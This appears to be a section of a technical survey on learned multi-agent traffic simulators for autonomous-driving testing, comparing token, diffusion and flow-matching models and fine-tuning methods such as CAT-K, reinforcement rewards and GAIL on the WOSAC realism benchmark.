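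Always picking the most likely token works even worse for a waiting car. Suppose that at each half-second step the model gives a probability of 0.8 to staying still and 0.2 to moving off. If the simulator always picks the most likely token, the car never leaves. With sampling, it leaves after five steps on average, or two and a half seconds.

Sampling from the whole vocabulary can also produce unrealistic movements. If the tokens ranked sixth or lower had a combined probability of 0.05 at every step, 56% of rollouts would contain at least one of them, and many of these tokens would be movements that no driver would make there. SMART samples only from the five most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Wu and colleagues chose this as a compromise between variety and accumulated error. This limit also removes any realistic but rare movement outside the top five.

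Developers can also tune sampling to the scoring rules. Philion and colleagues first got their best realism score by flattening Trajeglish's probabilities, so that a token ten times as likely as another became only 4.6 times as likely. They attributed this to WOSAC's scoring, in which a simulator loses far more for missing what happened than for getting the proportions wrong. After Waymo corrected its collision and off-road calculations, the unmodified probabilities scored best, at 0.644 compared with 0.608 for the flattened ones.

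### Why half a second

Shorter tokens follow a path more closely, but the model can learn very little from them. Almost every car keeps moving the same way over a tenth of a second. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model with such short steps can therefore reach a low training loss by copying the previous token, without learning anything about junctions or other drivers.

BehaviorGPT therefore predicts longer stretches of movement, called patches. For each patch, it outputs 16 alternative paths, each with a probability and a continuous distribution around it, rather than choosing a token from a vocabulary. On validation data it scored 0.678 with patches of 0.1 seconds, 0.727 with 0.5 seconds and 0.734 with 1 second.

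Longer patches also mean that road users react less often, so Zhou and colleagues kept the one-second patches but separately varied how often the model planned, discarding the unused part of each patch. Planning every second scored 0.7414, every half second 0.7473, and every fifth of a second 0.7342. The half-second version won the 2024 competition. They attribute its gain to quicker reactions and the loss at shorter intervals to less stable motion. Wu and colleagues report 0.7591 for the 7-million-parameter SMART under the 2024 rules, and 0.7614 for a version 14 times larger.

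### Choosing at the same moment

SMART computes the probabilities for all road users at once. None of them depends on what another road user picks in the same half second:

$$p_\theta\left(z^1_t,\dots,z^N_t\mid s_{<t},c\right)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta\left(z^i_t\mid s_{<t},c\right)$$

Multiplying separate probabilities for each road user's next move takes less computation than modeling the moves jointly. Two cars with 2,048 tokens each have 4.2 million possible pairs of moves, and a joint model would need a probability for each pair. Separate probabilities require only two lists of 2,048. One pass through the network produces the lists for every road user in the scene, and Wu and colleagues measured 5 to 20 milliseconds per step.

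The assumption that road users choose independently within a step fails when two drivers settle a conflict in that step. Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap together, and in the recordings exactly one goes first, each equally often. The model learns that each car goes with probability 0.5. If the choices are independent, both cars go in 25% of rollouts and both wait in another 25%, although neither outcome occurs in the recordings. Independent choices can avoid both outcomes only if the same car always goes first, which also contradicts the recordings.

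The next step can correct some of this, because each car's probabilities then depend on what the other has just done. If two cars have both moved off from a standstill, each has travelled perhaps 25 centimetres, and both can brake without harm. But two cars merging at 10 metres a second have each covered 5 metres and may already be touching.

Seff and colleagues defend the assumption with human reaction times. An unimpaired driver needs at least half a second to release the accelerator after the car in front brakes, so real drivers don't respond to each other within one step either. This argument is good for sudden events but weaker for the narrow gap, where drivers may have used eye contact or a turn signal to agree who goes first. Recorded boxes contain neither, so in the model's data the two cars coordinate for no visible reason.

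Trajeglish drops the assumption by putting the road users in order. The first chooses, the second chooses knowing what the first chose, and so on:

$$p_\theta\left(z^1_t,\dots,z^N_t\mid s_{<t},c\right)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta\left(z^i_t\mid z^1_t,\dots,z^{i-1}_t,s_{<t},c\right)$$

This product can represent any joint distribution. At the narrow gap, the first car goes or waits with equal probability, and the second does the opposite. The self-driving car always chooses first, so its software never needs the model's choices for that step.

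A model that chooses road users' moves one after another within each step can't compute them in parallel. For 128 road users and 16 steps, this takes 2,048 rounds instead of 16. Trajeglish, which has 80 steps in eight seconds, limits the computation by modelling groups of 24 nearby road users at a time.

Philion and colleagues compared Trajeglish with a version that could not see choices made within the same step. Seeing those choices reduced vehicle collisions, most clearly when the simulation started from a single moment of recorded traffic. It helped much less with four steps of history, presumably because a car's recent motion already shows whether it intends to go. Trajeglish's steps last a tenth of a second, while SMART's half-second tokens leave five times as long for a conflict to develop before other road users can respond. Assuming that road users choose independently within a step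 therefore probably hurts SMART more than it would hurt Trajeglish.

Most later tokenized models, including *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026), still have road users choose independently. In *Hi-FLoop*, Fan and Han (2026) argue that road users who choose their futures separately can end up with incompatible ones. Their model instead generates eight futures for the whole scene, picks one, and has all road users follow it for the full eight seconds, while their detailed movements still adapt every half second.

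### Movements missing from the vocabulary

A tokenized model can only produce movements in its vocabulary, or sequences of them. Since a token records a displacement rather than a speed, a car can still brake hard by following a 5-metre token with a 4-metre one, both of which are common. But the vocabulary may lack unusual shapes of movement, such as a sideways skid or a spin after an impact.

K-disks selects its tokens from recorded movements, so it cannot add a movement that nobody recorded, and it may pick up labelling errors. In *TrajTok*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that k-disks can select tokens that end far behind or beside the car, where no car could get in half a second. Its vocabularies also contain left-hand movements that have no right-hand counterpart.

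TrajTok first mirrors every recorded movement, so that left and right match. It then lays a fine grid over the area a road user could reach in half a second (for vehicles, each cell is 10 centimetres by 5) and marks the cells where recorded movements end. Next, it unmarks cells with few marked neighbours, which are probably errors, and marks empty cells with many marked neighbours, which probably represent possible movements that nobody recorded. Each marked cell then supplies one token. The vocabularies contain 8,040 tokens for vehicles, 3,001 for cyclists and 2,798 for pedestrians.

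The designers also changed the loss. Models such as SMART usually train with a small correction called label smoothing, which gives the recorded token a target of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. A token 5 centimetres from the right one then gets the same share as one 5 metres away. TrajTok gives nearby tokens more of the 0.1. An expanded version of the paper, *TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), tested the two changes separately on the SMART model, with a fifth of the training data and the 2024 scoring rules:

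| Vocabulary | Even smoothing | Smoothing by distance |
|---|---|---|
| k-disks | 0.7443 | 0.7584 |
| TrajTok | 0.7597 | 0.7702 |

The new loss helped k-disks almost as much as the new vocabulary did. With the new loss, a plain grid scored 0.7527 and k-means scored 0.7476. On the 2025 leaderboard, where the models were trained on all the data, the complete TrajTok system scored 0.7852 and SMART with k-disks scored 0.7814. This gap of 0.0038 is much smaller than the one in the table. The scoring rules had changed, but a better vocabulary may also matter less with more training data.

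TrajTok's clearer advantage is that its vocabulary depends less on the recordings used to build it. Zhang and colleagues built vocabularies from nuScenes, a much smaller dataset, then trained and tested on Waymo's recordings as before. The score fell by 0.023 with k-disks and by 0.006 with TrajTok.

A larger vocabulary is not always better. In the 2025 tests, k-disks scored 0.7414 with 1,024 tokens per type of road user, 0.7446 with 2,048 and 0.7429 with 3,072. More tokens reduce the rounding error, but each token appears less often in training. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) uses 2,048 k-disks tokens. *Apollo World* (2026) also uses 2,048 tokens, but first groups the recorded movements by pattern and samples from each group so that common movements do not crowd out rare ones.

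*Flow-ERD* (2026) samples continuous movements instead of using a vocabulary, on the grounds that a token model can only approximate a movement missing from its vocabulary by the nearest token. The paper also notes that every token is a movement that suits its type of road user, so a token model never feeds an impossible movement back into its own input. A continuous model has to learn from data which movements are possible, and when it gets one wrong, the next step starts from a position that no recorded car was ever in.

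## Generating the whole scene at once by diffusion

Token models advance traffic half a second at a time, and most generate each road user's move independently within a step. Diffusion models generate several seconds of movement for all road users together. They start with a table of random numbers and gradually remove the randomness until the numbers describe plausible driving. Image generators use the same method on pixels instead of positions.

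### A scene as a table of numbers

*SceneDiffuser* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues at Waymo, 2024) represents a traffic scene as a table with three dimensions, called the scene tensor. The dimensions are road users (up to 128), time steps (91 for a 9.1-second clip) and features (position, heading, length, width, height and type).

The features need similar scales because the model adds the same amount of noise to each. SceneDiffuser measures positions from the tested vehicle's position just before the simulation starts and divides them by 80, so a car 40 metres ahead has the value 0.5. The network receives the road map and traffic lights as fixed information, separate from the table.

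### Adding noise and removing it

In training, the program takes a recorded scene $x$, picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes in random numbers $\epsilon$ drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

$$z_t=\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon,\qquad \alpha_t=\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2}\right),\quad \sigma_t=\sin\left(\frac{\pi t}{2}\right)$$

At $t=0$ the recording is intact, and at $t=1$ only noise is left. For example, the car 40 metres ahead has $x=0.5$. With a noise level of 0.5 and a random draw of $\epsilon=1$, both multipliers are 0.707, so $z = 0.707 \times 0.5 + 0.707 \times 1 \approx 1.061$, which corresponds to a position 85 metres ahead.

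The network sees $z_t$ and $t$ and has to work out the original value. SceneDiffuser's network predicts a combination of the noise and the recording, called $v$, from which the program recovers the recording:

$$v_t=\alpha_t\epsilon-\sigma_t x,\qquad \hat x=\alpha_t z_t-\sigma_t \hat v$$

In the example, $v$ is about 0.354. A network that predicts it exactly gives $0.707\times1.061-0.707\times0.354=0.5$, the true position.

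Predicting the noise alone would also determine $x$, but the program would have to divide by $\alpha_t$, which is close to zero when the noise is strong. At $t=0.9$, an error of 0.01 in the predicted noise would move the car by 5 metres. The same error in $v$ moves it by 0.8 metres. Training minimizes the average squared error in $v$:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\left\lVert \hat v_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal C)-v_t\right\rVert^2\right]$$

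Here $\mathcal C$ contains the map, the traffic lights and any cells of the table that the model already knows.

To generate a scene, the program fills the unknown cells with pure noise, and the network estimates the clean scene. The program then mixes that estimate with the current noisy table to get a slightly less noisy one, and repeats. SceneDiffuser takes 16 such steps.

At a fork, a network trained with a squared error to predict positions directly steers into the divider. Diffusion also uses a squared error, but it avoids the divider because it settles the outcome gradually. Suppose the left branch is at $-1$, the right branch is at $+1$, both are equally common, and the noisy value is 0.5. At $t=0.9$ that value is nearly all noise, so the best estimate of the true position is 0.08, close to the middle, and the sampler moves only slightly towards it. At $t=0.3$ a value of 0.5 is strong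 evidence for the right branch, and the best estimate is 0.97. As the noise shrinks, each sample ends up on one side or the other.

The same process can determine which of two cars goes first through a narrow gap. Attention connects the road users at every denoising step, so if one car's noisy path leans towards going first, the network's estimate for the other leans towards waiting. When Jiang and colleagues removed that attention, the collision rate roughly tripled and the realism score fell by 14.5%.

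### One model for several jobs

The model's task depends on which cells the program fills in beforehand. The program marks these cells with a mask and, at each denoising step, overwrites the network's output there with the known values.

To predict behaviour, the program fills in every road user's past and present, and the model generates the future. To populate a scene, the program fills in the complete paths of a few road users, and the model adds the others. A third mask keeps randomly chosen cells, so a user can fix, say, a motorcyclist's position three seconds from now without specifying its heading. Training on all these tasks also helps with ordinary prediction, as a model trained only to predict behaviour had a 40% higher collision rate.

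Fixing a few cells doesn't guarantee a sensible scene. Jiang and colleagues tested four requests: a cut-in, a tailgater, an S-shaped manoeuvre around the tested vehicle, and traffic on both sides of it. They wrote the constraints for the first two by hand, and a language model wrote the other two from a description. They judged 25 scenes for each request by eye, counting a scene as a success if the added road users overlapped nobody and moved as intended. Of the 100 scenes, 40 succeeded.

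Some requirements, such as "no two cars overlap", do not correspond to particular cells. SceneDiffuser handles them by correcting the estimated clean scene at every denoising step, for example by pushing overlapping cars apart. In tests where the model generated whole scenes, this raised the score from 0.516 to 0.558, while the recordings scored 0.593. Correcting only once, at the end, also removed the overlaps but left unrealistic layouts. The correction has to shift a car's whole path, because if only a few points change, the network tends to undo the change at the next step.

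The model uses the recording to determine which road users are present at each moment. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan et al.) removed this restriction for trips across a city.

### Spreading the denoising over simulated time

Generating all eight seconds at once takes the least computation, at 16 network calls. Other road users then can't respond to the tested vehicle, so this is an open-loop prediction and not a valid WOSAC entry. The obvious fix is to generate a new plan every tenth of a second and use only its first step, which takes 16 calls for each of 80 steps, or 1,280 in all.

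This method is also less realistic. Each new plan starts from fresh noise, so one plan may have a car turn left and the next may have it go straight. Jiang and colleagues measured a realism score of 0.492 for this method, compared with 0.730 for the single open-loop plan.

Their solution, amortized diffusion, keeps one plan and gives each future moment its own noise level. The next tenth of a second is almost clean, the moment four seconds ahead has a noise level of 0.5, and the moment eight seconds ahead is pure noise. A rollout goes like this:

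1. The model generates an eight-second plan in 16 calls, and the program adds noise that rises with distance into the future.
2. One network call makes every future moment slightly cleaner.
3. The nearest moment is now finished. It becomes part of the past, and the program adds a new moment of pure noise at the far end.
4. The program returns to step 2, once for each tenth of a second.

This takes 96 calls in total, about a thirteenth of 1,280. The near future is mostly fixed while the far future can still change, which is roughly how a driver plans. Half of the training examples use this rising pattern of noise, and the other half use a single noise level for the whole table.

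| Method | Network calls for 8 seconds | Score, medium model | Score, large model | Can road users respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, no replanning | 16 | 0.730 | 0.736 | No |
| New plan every 0.1 seconds | 1,280 | 0.492 | not given | Yes |
| Amortized diffusion | 96 | 0.673 | 0.703 | Yes |

The large amortized model had a collision rate of 6.4%. Jiang and colleagues list rates of 7.6% for the token model Trajeglish and 9.0% for MVTE, and the rate in the recordings was 2.8%. But the amortized model's realism score was 0.703, below Trajeglish's 0.735. It trailed Trajeglish most on turning movements and on leaving the road, where it scored 0.833 and Trajeglish scored 0.884.

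The comparison slightly favours SceneDiffuser. Its model was given data from the recording on when each road user would be visible, including in the future. It also moved the tested vehicle together with all the other road users, although WOSAC requires a separate policy for that vehicle.

### Versatile Behavior Diffusion

SceneDiffuser generates positions, and nothing in its design stops a generated car from sliding sideways. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes VBD, a model that instead generates each road user's acceleration and rate of turning, then converts these into a path with a simple motion formula. The conversion loses little accuracy. Paths rebuilt from recorded accelerations and turns were off by an average of 0.22 metres over eight seconds.

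Small errors in acceleration add up, however. A constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts a car 3.2 metres out of place after eight seconds. VBD therefore computes its loss on the paths that the accelerations produce. When the researchers instead trained the same network to match the accelerations or the noise, the simulated cars ignored the road layout or moved incoherently.

VBD also contains a predictor that lists 64 possible paths for each road user separately, with probabilities, which allowed a direct comparison between joint generation and separate prediction. In 500 interactive scenes, with a new plan every second, simulated agents collided in 5.61% of cases when each followed its own most likely path and in 2.47% with joint diffusion. The share leaving the road fell from 6.19% to 1.21%.

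Users can steer VBD without retraining it, by a method called guidance. The user writes a function $\mathcal J$ that is high when the scene has the desired property, for example when a chosen car ends near a goal. At denoising step $k$, the program nudges the next noisy table in the direction that raises $\mathcal J$:

$$\tilde\mu_k=\mu_k+\lambda\sigma_k\nabla \mathcal J\left(\mathcal D_\theta(\tilde u_k)\right)$$

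The symbol $\tilde u_k$ is the current noisy table of actions, $\mathcal D_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the clean table, and $\mu_k$ is the average of the next table without guidance. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. In one example, the guidance acted on a single car, giving it a goal that it could reach only by running a stop sign. VBD generated a scene in which another, unguided car gave way. Guidance designed to keep cars apart reduced collisions from 2.47% to 1.11%.

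Guidance is slow because each adjustment requires computing a gradient through the network. On a gaming graphics card, generating one plan with all 50 denoising steps took 1.48 seconds without guidance and 6.33 seconds with it. With five steps, the times fell to 0.16 and 0.55 seconds, and the collision rate was slightly lower both with and without guidance. The researchers suggest that the road and surrounding traffic determine so much that one step gives a plausible scene, and later steps mainly add variety.

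VBD's realism score was 0.720, against 0.759 for the token model SMART. It isn't clear how reactive the simulated agents were in that test. Huang and colleagues describe replanning once a second, but Jiang and colleagues report that VBD's developers had found that this took too much computation for the full test set, and list the 0.720 score as a result without replanning.

### Diffusion models compared with token models

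Generating all road users together should give diffusion an advantage wherever two of them have to resolve a conflict. It clearly beats generating whole paths separately, but a token model gets much of the same benefit by reacting every half second. *MDG* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports collision rates over eight seconds on Waymo's recordings of 9.99% for a model that predicted each path separately, 6.43% for the diffusion model VBD and 4.99% for the token model SMART.

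Their own model, MDG, had the lowest collision rate, 4.42%. It gives every road user at every time step its own noise level during training, and can generate a scene in a single denoising step. By the argument about the fork, one step should produce something close to an average of the possible futures. The researchers did find less variety with one step. With five steps, the best of several samples came closer to the recording, but the collision rate rose to 4.88%. For WOSAC they used one step and replanned every second, which gave the simulated agents seven further chances to correct course.

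One-step generation also removed much of the difference in computing time. Huang and colleagues measured 254 milliseconds for SMART, 253 for MDG with one step and 1,115 for MDG with five. If these times are for a full eight-second future, as seems likely from the test, one-step MDG would need about two seconds for a WOSAC rollout because it plans eight times. Guidance over five steps took 9.1 seconds with VBD and 1.2 seconds with MDG.

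The clearest advantage of diffusion models has been that they are easier to control. A token model generates the next half second of motion without representing where the car should end up, so it is hard to make the car reach a given place at a given time. Peng and colleagues describe token models as stronger in long closed-loop runs but harder to control directly. Diffusion models still often miss their targets, however. Huang and colleagues set the recorded end points as goals in 1,000 scenes, and guided VBD reached 43.8% of them and MDG 48.9%. A method that chose the separately predicted path ending nearest the goal reached 69.3%, but its collision rate was 15.1%, against 5.4% for MDG.

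*Decoupled Diffusion Sparks Adaptive Scene Generation* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a model called Nexus. Like amortized diffusion, Nexus finishes the near future first and keeps adding noisy moments at the far end. It also gives a goal in the distant future a noise level of zero, so the network treats the goal as known and uses both it and the present to fill in the time between. If the tested vehicle does something unexpected, the program overwrites that vehicle's cells, and the next denoising step accounts for the change.

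*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) reports that only 32% of the scenes Nexus generated on the nuPlan dataset were free of collisions, road departures and physically impossible movements. Adjusting the samples during denoising raised this to 72% without further training. The test is strict, because one faulty road user makes the whole scene invalid.

In WOSAC's 2024 rankings, SceneDiffuser was 0.056 behind SMART. Under the 2025 rules, models that generate continuous movement by denoising have caught up with token models and narrowly passed them. The figures below are from *Flow-ERD*, with each group of features scored from 0 to 1:

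| Simulator | Method | Motion | Interaction | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Tokens | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 | 0.7814 |
| TrajTok | Tokens | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 | 0.7852 |
| MDG | One-step denoising | 0.4928 | 0.8099 | 0.9183 | 0.7844 |
| Flow-ERD, before fine-tuning | Flow matching | 0.4955 | 0.8094 | 0.9178 | 0.7845 |
| DecompGAIL | Tokens, fine-tuned | 0.4919 | 0.8152 | 0.9176 | 0.7864 |
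| Flow-ERD | Flow matching, fine-tuned | 0.5062 | 0.8110 | 0.9190 | 0.7878 |

Flow-ERD scores 0.0014 higher than the best token model because its motion is smoother or more natural, though DecompGAIL scores higher on interaction. Flow-ERD uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns to move a noise sample in a straight line towards a recorded one. For each tenth of a second, it outputs a forward movement, a sideways movement and a turn. The simulator ignores the sideways movement for cars and cyclists but uses all three for pedestrians. Allowing sideways movement for all road users, or for none, lowered the score by about 0.001.

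Flow-ERD takes much of its structure from SMART, including the way it summarizes the past and the half-second interval between plans. Road users appear to affect each other only through that summary, because the part of the network that removes noise processes each road user's future separately. If so, Flow-ERD generates each road user's motion independently within each half second, as SMART does, and the model with the highest score in this comparison does not generate the whole scene jointly.

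It is also slower than the token models. Flow-ERD makes 16 plans of 16 steps each for an eight-second rollout. This takes 2.09 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, or about 130 milliseconds per half second of simulated traffic. SMART took 5 to 20 milliseconds for the same interval, though on different hardware.

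## Why small errors grow during a simulation, and how training reduces them

In a closed loop, a traffic model predicts from positions it produced itself, which are slightly wrong from the first step. Its training recordings contain few examples of drivers recovering from such errors, so each prediction tends to be a little worse than the last. Researchers call this growth compounding error. Its cause is covariate shift, the difference between the model's inputs in training and its inputs in a rollout.

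### A car that drifts three centimetres per step

Suppose a model places a car 3 centimetres too far to the left at every half-second step. The car's offset is then part of the model's next input. Let $e_t$ be the offset in centimetres after step $t$, and $g$ the fraction of the existing offset that the next prediction adds to it:

$$e_{t+1}=(1+g)\,e_t+3,\qquad e_0=0$$

| What the next prediction does with an existing offset | $g$ | Offset after 4 seconds | Offset after 8 seconds |
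|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a fifth of it | −0.2 | 12 cm | 15 cm |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 24 cm | 48 cm |
| Enlarges it by a fifth | 0.2 | 49 cm | 262 cm |

A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side. With $g=0.2$, it crosses the lane line after a little more than five seconds and ends up mostly in the next lane. A positive $g$ is quite plausible because, in recordings, a car that keeps moving left is usually changing lanes, so a model may well predict more movement to the left.

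Halving the error per step to 1.5 centimetres would still leave the car 1.3 metres off. With the original 3-centimetre error and $g=-0.2$, the car never gets more than 15 centimetres off. In this example, steering a misplaced car back reduces the final error much more than placing it more accurately at each step.

Errors also spread between road users. Fan and Han point out that a small error in one car's position or speed can change which cars are its neighbours and who has right of way. If a simulated car reaches a junction half a second late, another driver may go first, and every later movement at the junction then differs from the recording.

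The effect of compounding error on benchmark scores is harder to estimate. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) presents a model with no closed-loop fine-tuning that scored 0.7145 on WOSAC's 2025 test. According to the paper, most of the gap between this model and the leaders comes from collisions and road departures, which is consistent with compounding error. But SMART scores 0.7814 without closed-loop fine-tuning, so much of the gap probably has other causes.

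### CAT-K: training on the model's own mistakes

SMART's designers put deliberate mistakes into the training data, but random slips are not the same as the errors a trained network makes. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* uses the network's own errors instead. Its method is called CAT-K, for "closest among top K". Starting from a trained SMART model and a recorded scene, the program does the following at each half-second step:

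1. The network gives every token a probability, based on where the road users now are in the simulation.
2. For each road user, the program takes the $K$ most probable tokens and applies the one that ends nearest to the recorded position.
3. The program also finds the token in the whole vocabulary that would have ended nearest to the recorded position. This token is the training target for the step.

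If $x_t$ is the recorded box, $\hat x_{t-1}$ the simulated box one step earlier, $\oplus$ the application of a token and $d$ the distance between boxes, the applied token $\hat z_t$ and the target $\tilde z_t$ are

$$\hat z_t=\arg\min_{z\,\in\,\text{top }K} d\left(\hat x_{t-1}\oplus z,\;x_t\right),\qquad \tilde z_t=\arg\min_{z\,\in\,\mathcal V} d\left(\hat x_{t-1}\oplus z,\;x_t\right)$$

The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, with $\tilde z_t$ in place of the recorded token. If the drifting car is 15 centimetres too far left, its target is a token that moves it forward and about 15 centimetres to the right. Training makes that token more probable when the car is in that position, which pushes $g$ below zero.

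The choice of $K$ matters most at a fork. Suppose the recorded car went left. If the program sampled freely, half the rollouts would go right, and the training target would be a swerve back across the divider. Choosing the token closest to the recording from the $K$ most probable keeps the car on the recorded branch, as long as a left-turning token is among them. If $K$ covered the whole vocabulary, the rollout would be the recording converted into tokens, with none of the network's own errors.

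CAT-K raised SMART's score on the 2025 test from 0.7814 to 0.7846. According to the breakdown in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, about half of that gain came from the motion features, mainly speed, whose score rose from 0.372 to 0.387. The collision score barely changed, from 0.9693 to 0.9702.

*DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that CAT-K cannot remove covariate shift completely, because its training rollouts stay close to the recording while those in a real simulation do not. Longer training also didn't help when Ahmadi and colleagues ran CAT-K on their own SMART model. The score peaked at 0.7810 after half an epoch (half a pass through the training scenes) and had fallen to 0.7798 after five epochs.

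Fan and Han produce wrong positions for training in another way. A frozen network generates the first part of each rollout, and a second network learns to continue from there. The second network therefore trains on the kind of input it will get in use, and its training can't damage the first.

### Using the realism score as a reward

CAT-K compares each token with a recorded position. A collision, however, is a yes-or-no result of many tokens from at least two road users, and it provides no gradient for training. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this gradient because it generates complete rollouts, scores them, and then makes the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. WOSAC's existing realism score can serve as the reward.

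SMART-R1, the model in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, compares the score $r$ with a fixed threshold $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal L=-\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\bar\pi_\theta}\,(r-\alpha)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the network gave to the tokens it used, and $\bar\pi_\theta$ is the same number treated as a constant, so the fraction equals 1 and only its gradient has an effect. The threshold is 0.77, roughly the model's average score before this stage, so training makes the tokens more probable after a score of 0.79 and less probable after a score of 0.74. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the network's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. With $\beta=0.04$, this term keeps the network from raising its score by abandoning what it learned from recordings.

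The designers ran 16 epochs of CAT-K, then the reinforcement stage, then 16 more epochs of CAT-K to bring the model back towards the recorded behaviour. They compared this sequence with shorter ones on 2% of the validation scenes:

| Training after the first imitation stage | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7725 |
| CAT-K | 0.7734 |
| CAT-K, then more CAT-K | 0.7730 |
| CAT-K, then reinforcement | 0.7740 |
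| CAT-K, reinforcement, CAT-K | 0.7746 |

These differences are very small for a test on about 880 scenes. A similar model tested on all 44,097 validation scenes had a standard error of 0.0003 (Ahmadi et al.), which implies about 0.002 on 880 scenes. The highest and lowest scores in the table differ by 0.0021. Every version ran on the same scenes, which removes some of the noise from the comparison, but the order of the middle rows is weak evidence of which versions are better.

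SMART-R1 scores 0.7858 on the full test set, 0.0012 higher than CAT-K alone. About 60% of that increase came from the off-road feature, whose score rose from 0.9524 to 0.9554.

Three standard reinforcement learning methods did worse in the same small test, lowering the CAT-K model's score from 0.7734 to 0.7611 (PPO), 0.7682 (DPO) and 0.7701 (GRPO). GRPO compares each rollout with the average of a group from the same scene, and the SMART-R1 paper describes that average as too unreliable a reference.

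*Learning Rollout from Sampling* reports the opposite, that GRPO improved both SMART and the CAT-K model, with larger gains on hard scenes than on easy ones. The method fine-tunes for a single epoch, freezes most of the network and compares 32 rollouts per scene. These choices keep the model close to its starting point and make the average less noisy, which may explain the disagreement.

### Giving each rollout its share of the credit

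WOSAC gives one score to a set of 32 rollouts, so the score alone does not show which rollouts were good. In RLFTSim, Ahmadi and colleagues solve this by leaving out one rollout at a time. Let $R_{-i}$ be the realism score of the set without rollout $i$. The reward for rollout $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_{-j}\;-\;R_{-i}$$

Suppose there are four rollouts, as in training, and the scores without each of them are 0.76, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.80. Each rollout's reward is the average of these scores, 0.78, minus the score without that rollout, so the rewards are +0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02. The first rollout gets a positive reward because the set scores below average without it, and the fourth gets a negative reward because the set scores above average without it.

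The alternative of scoring each rollout on its own and subtracting the average score of the others gives a noisy reward, because each histogram is built from only one rollout. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the variance of this reward stays roughly constant as the number of rollouts $N$ grows, while the variance of the leave-one-out reward falls as $1/N^2$.

They fine-tuned SMART with several rewards and tested the results on 8,800 validation scenes:

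| Reward | Realism score | Road users that collide | Road users that leave the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% |
| Leave-one-out realism | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% |
| Penalties for collisions, leaving the road and distance from the recording | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% |
| Penalties for collisions and leaving the road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% |

Directly penalizing collisions and road departures made both rarer but did not raise the realism score, so the model must have lost as much on the other features as it gained on these two. The realism reward reduced collisions almost as much and also raised the score.

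On all 44,097 validation scenes, the realism reward raised the score about half as much, from 0.7804 to 0.7830. With a weaker starting model, trained for only one epoch, the score rose much more, from 0.7507 to 0.7642. CAT-K started from the same reference model as RLFTSim and reached 0.7810.

Copies of the recordings scored 0.8293 on the same 8,800 scenes, which is the practical ceiling. RLFTSim closed about a tenth of the gap between SMART and that ceiling, and it reached its best score within the first epoch. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the metric.

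Fine-tuning can also make a token model easier to steer. Ahmadi and colleagues added a small reward for passing within 2 metres of a given point. The share of road users that missed their point fell from 16.6% to 9.2%, and the realism score fell by only 0.001. They then gave the tested vehicle points that required a different manoeuvre from the recorded one, such as a left turn instead of a right. The vehicle passed 43% of these points with the original model and 75% with the best fine-tuned version.

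### A reward learned from recordings

Guo and colleagues train the best-scoring token model with generative adversarial imitation learning and don't use CAT-K or the realism score. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish recorded driving from simulated driving. The traffic model gets a high reward when the discriminator rates its driving as probably recorded. This method is known to be unstable with many road users.

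Guo and colleagues trace much of the instability to the discriminator giving cars low rewards for what their neighbours do. If two simulated cars crash near a third that is driving normally, the third also gets a low reward, because such scenes hardly ever occur in the recordings. The reward becomes noisier as the discriminator takes in more neighbours.

Their model, DecompGAIL, splits the judgement into parts. The discriminator gives one score $S_i$ to car $i$'s movement on the map, and another score $I_{ij}$ to each pair of that car and a neighbour $j$. It never scores two neighbours against each other when it judges car $i$:

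$$r_i=-\log(1-S_i)-\sum_j w_{ij}\log(1-I_{ij})$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ shrinks with distance. Each car also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, so that it doesn't improve its own driving at their expense. On 880 validation scenes, this training raised the total from 0.7836 to 0.7889 and the collision feature from 0.967 to 0.984.

### How close the top scores are

The table gives the official 2025 test scores as Guo and colleagues list them, with minADE, the distance in metres between the recording and the closest of the 32 rollouts.

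| Model | Training after the first imitation stage | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompGAIL | Discriminator reward | 0.7864 | 1.42 |
| SMART-R1 | CAT-K, realism reward, CAT-K | 0.7858 | 1.29 |
| RLFTSim | Leave-one-out realism reward | 0.7857 | 1.33 |
| TrajTok | None, but a larger vocabulary | 0.7852 | 1.32 |
| SMART with CAT-K | CAT-K | 0.7846 | 1.31 |
| SMART | None | 0.7814 | 1.39 |

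SMART-R1 ranked first on the leaderboard when it was submitted in 2025, and DecompGAIL passed it that October. Flow-ERD, the flow-matching model from the previous section, has since scored 0.7878. Entries without a published paper may have scored even higher.

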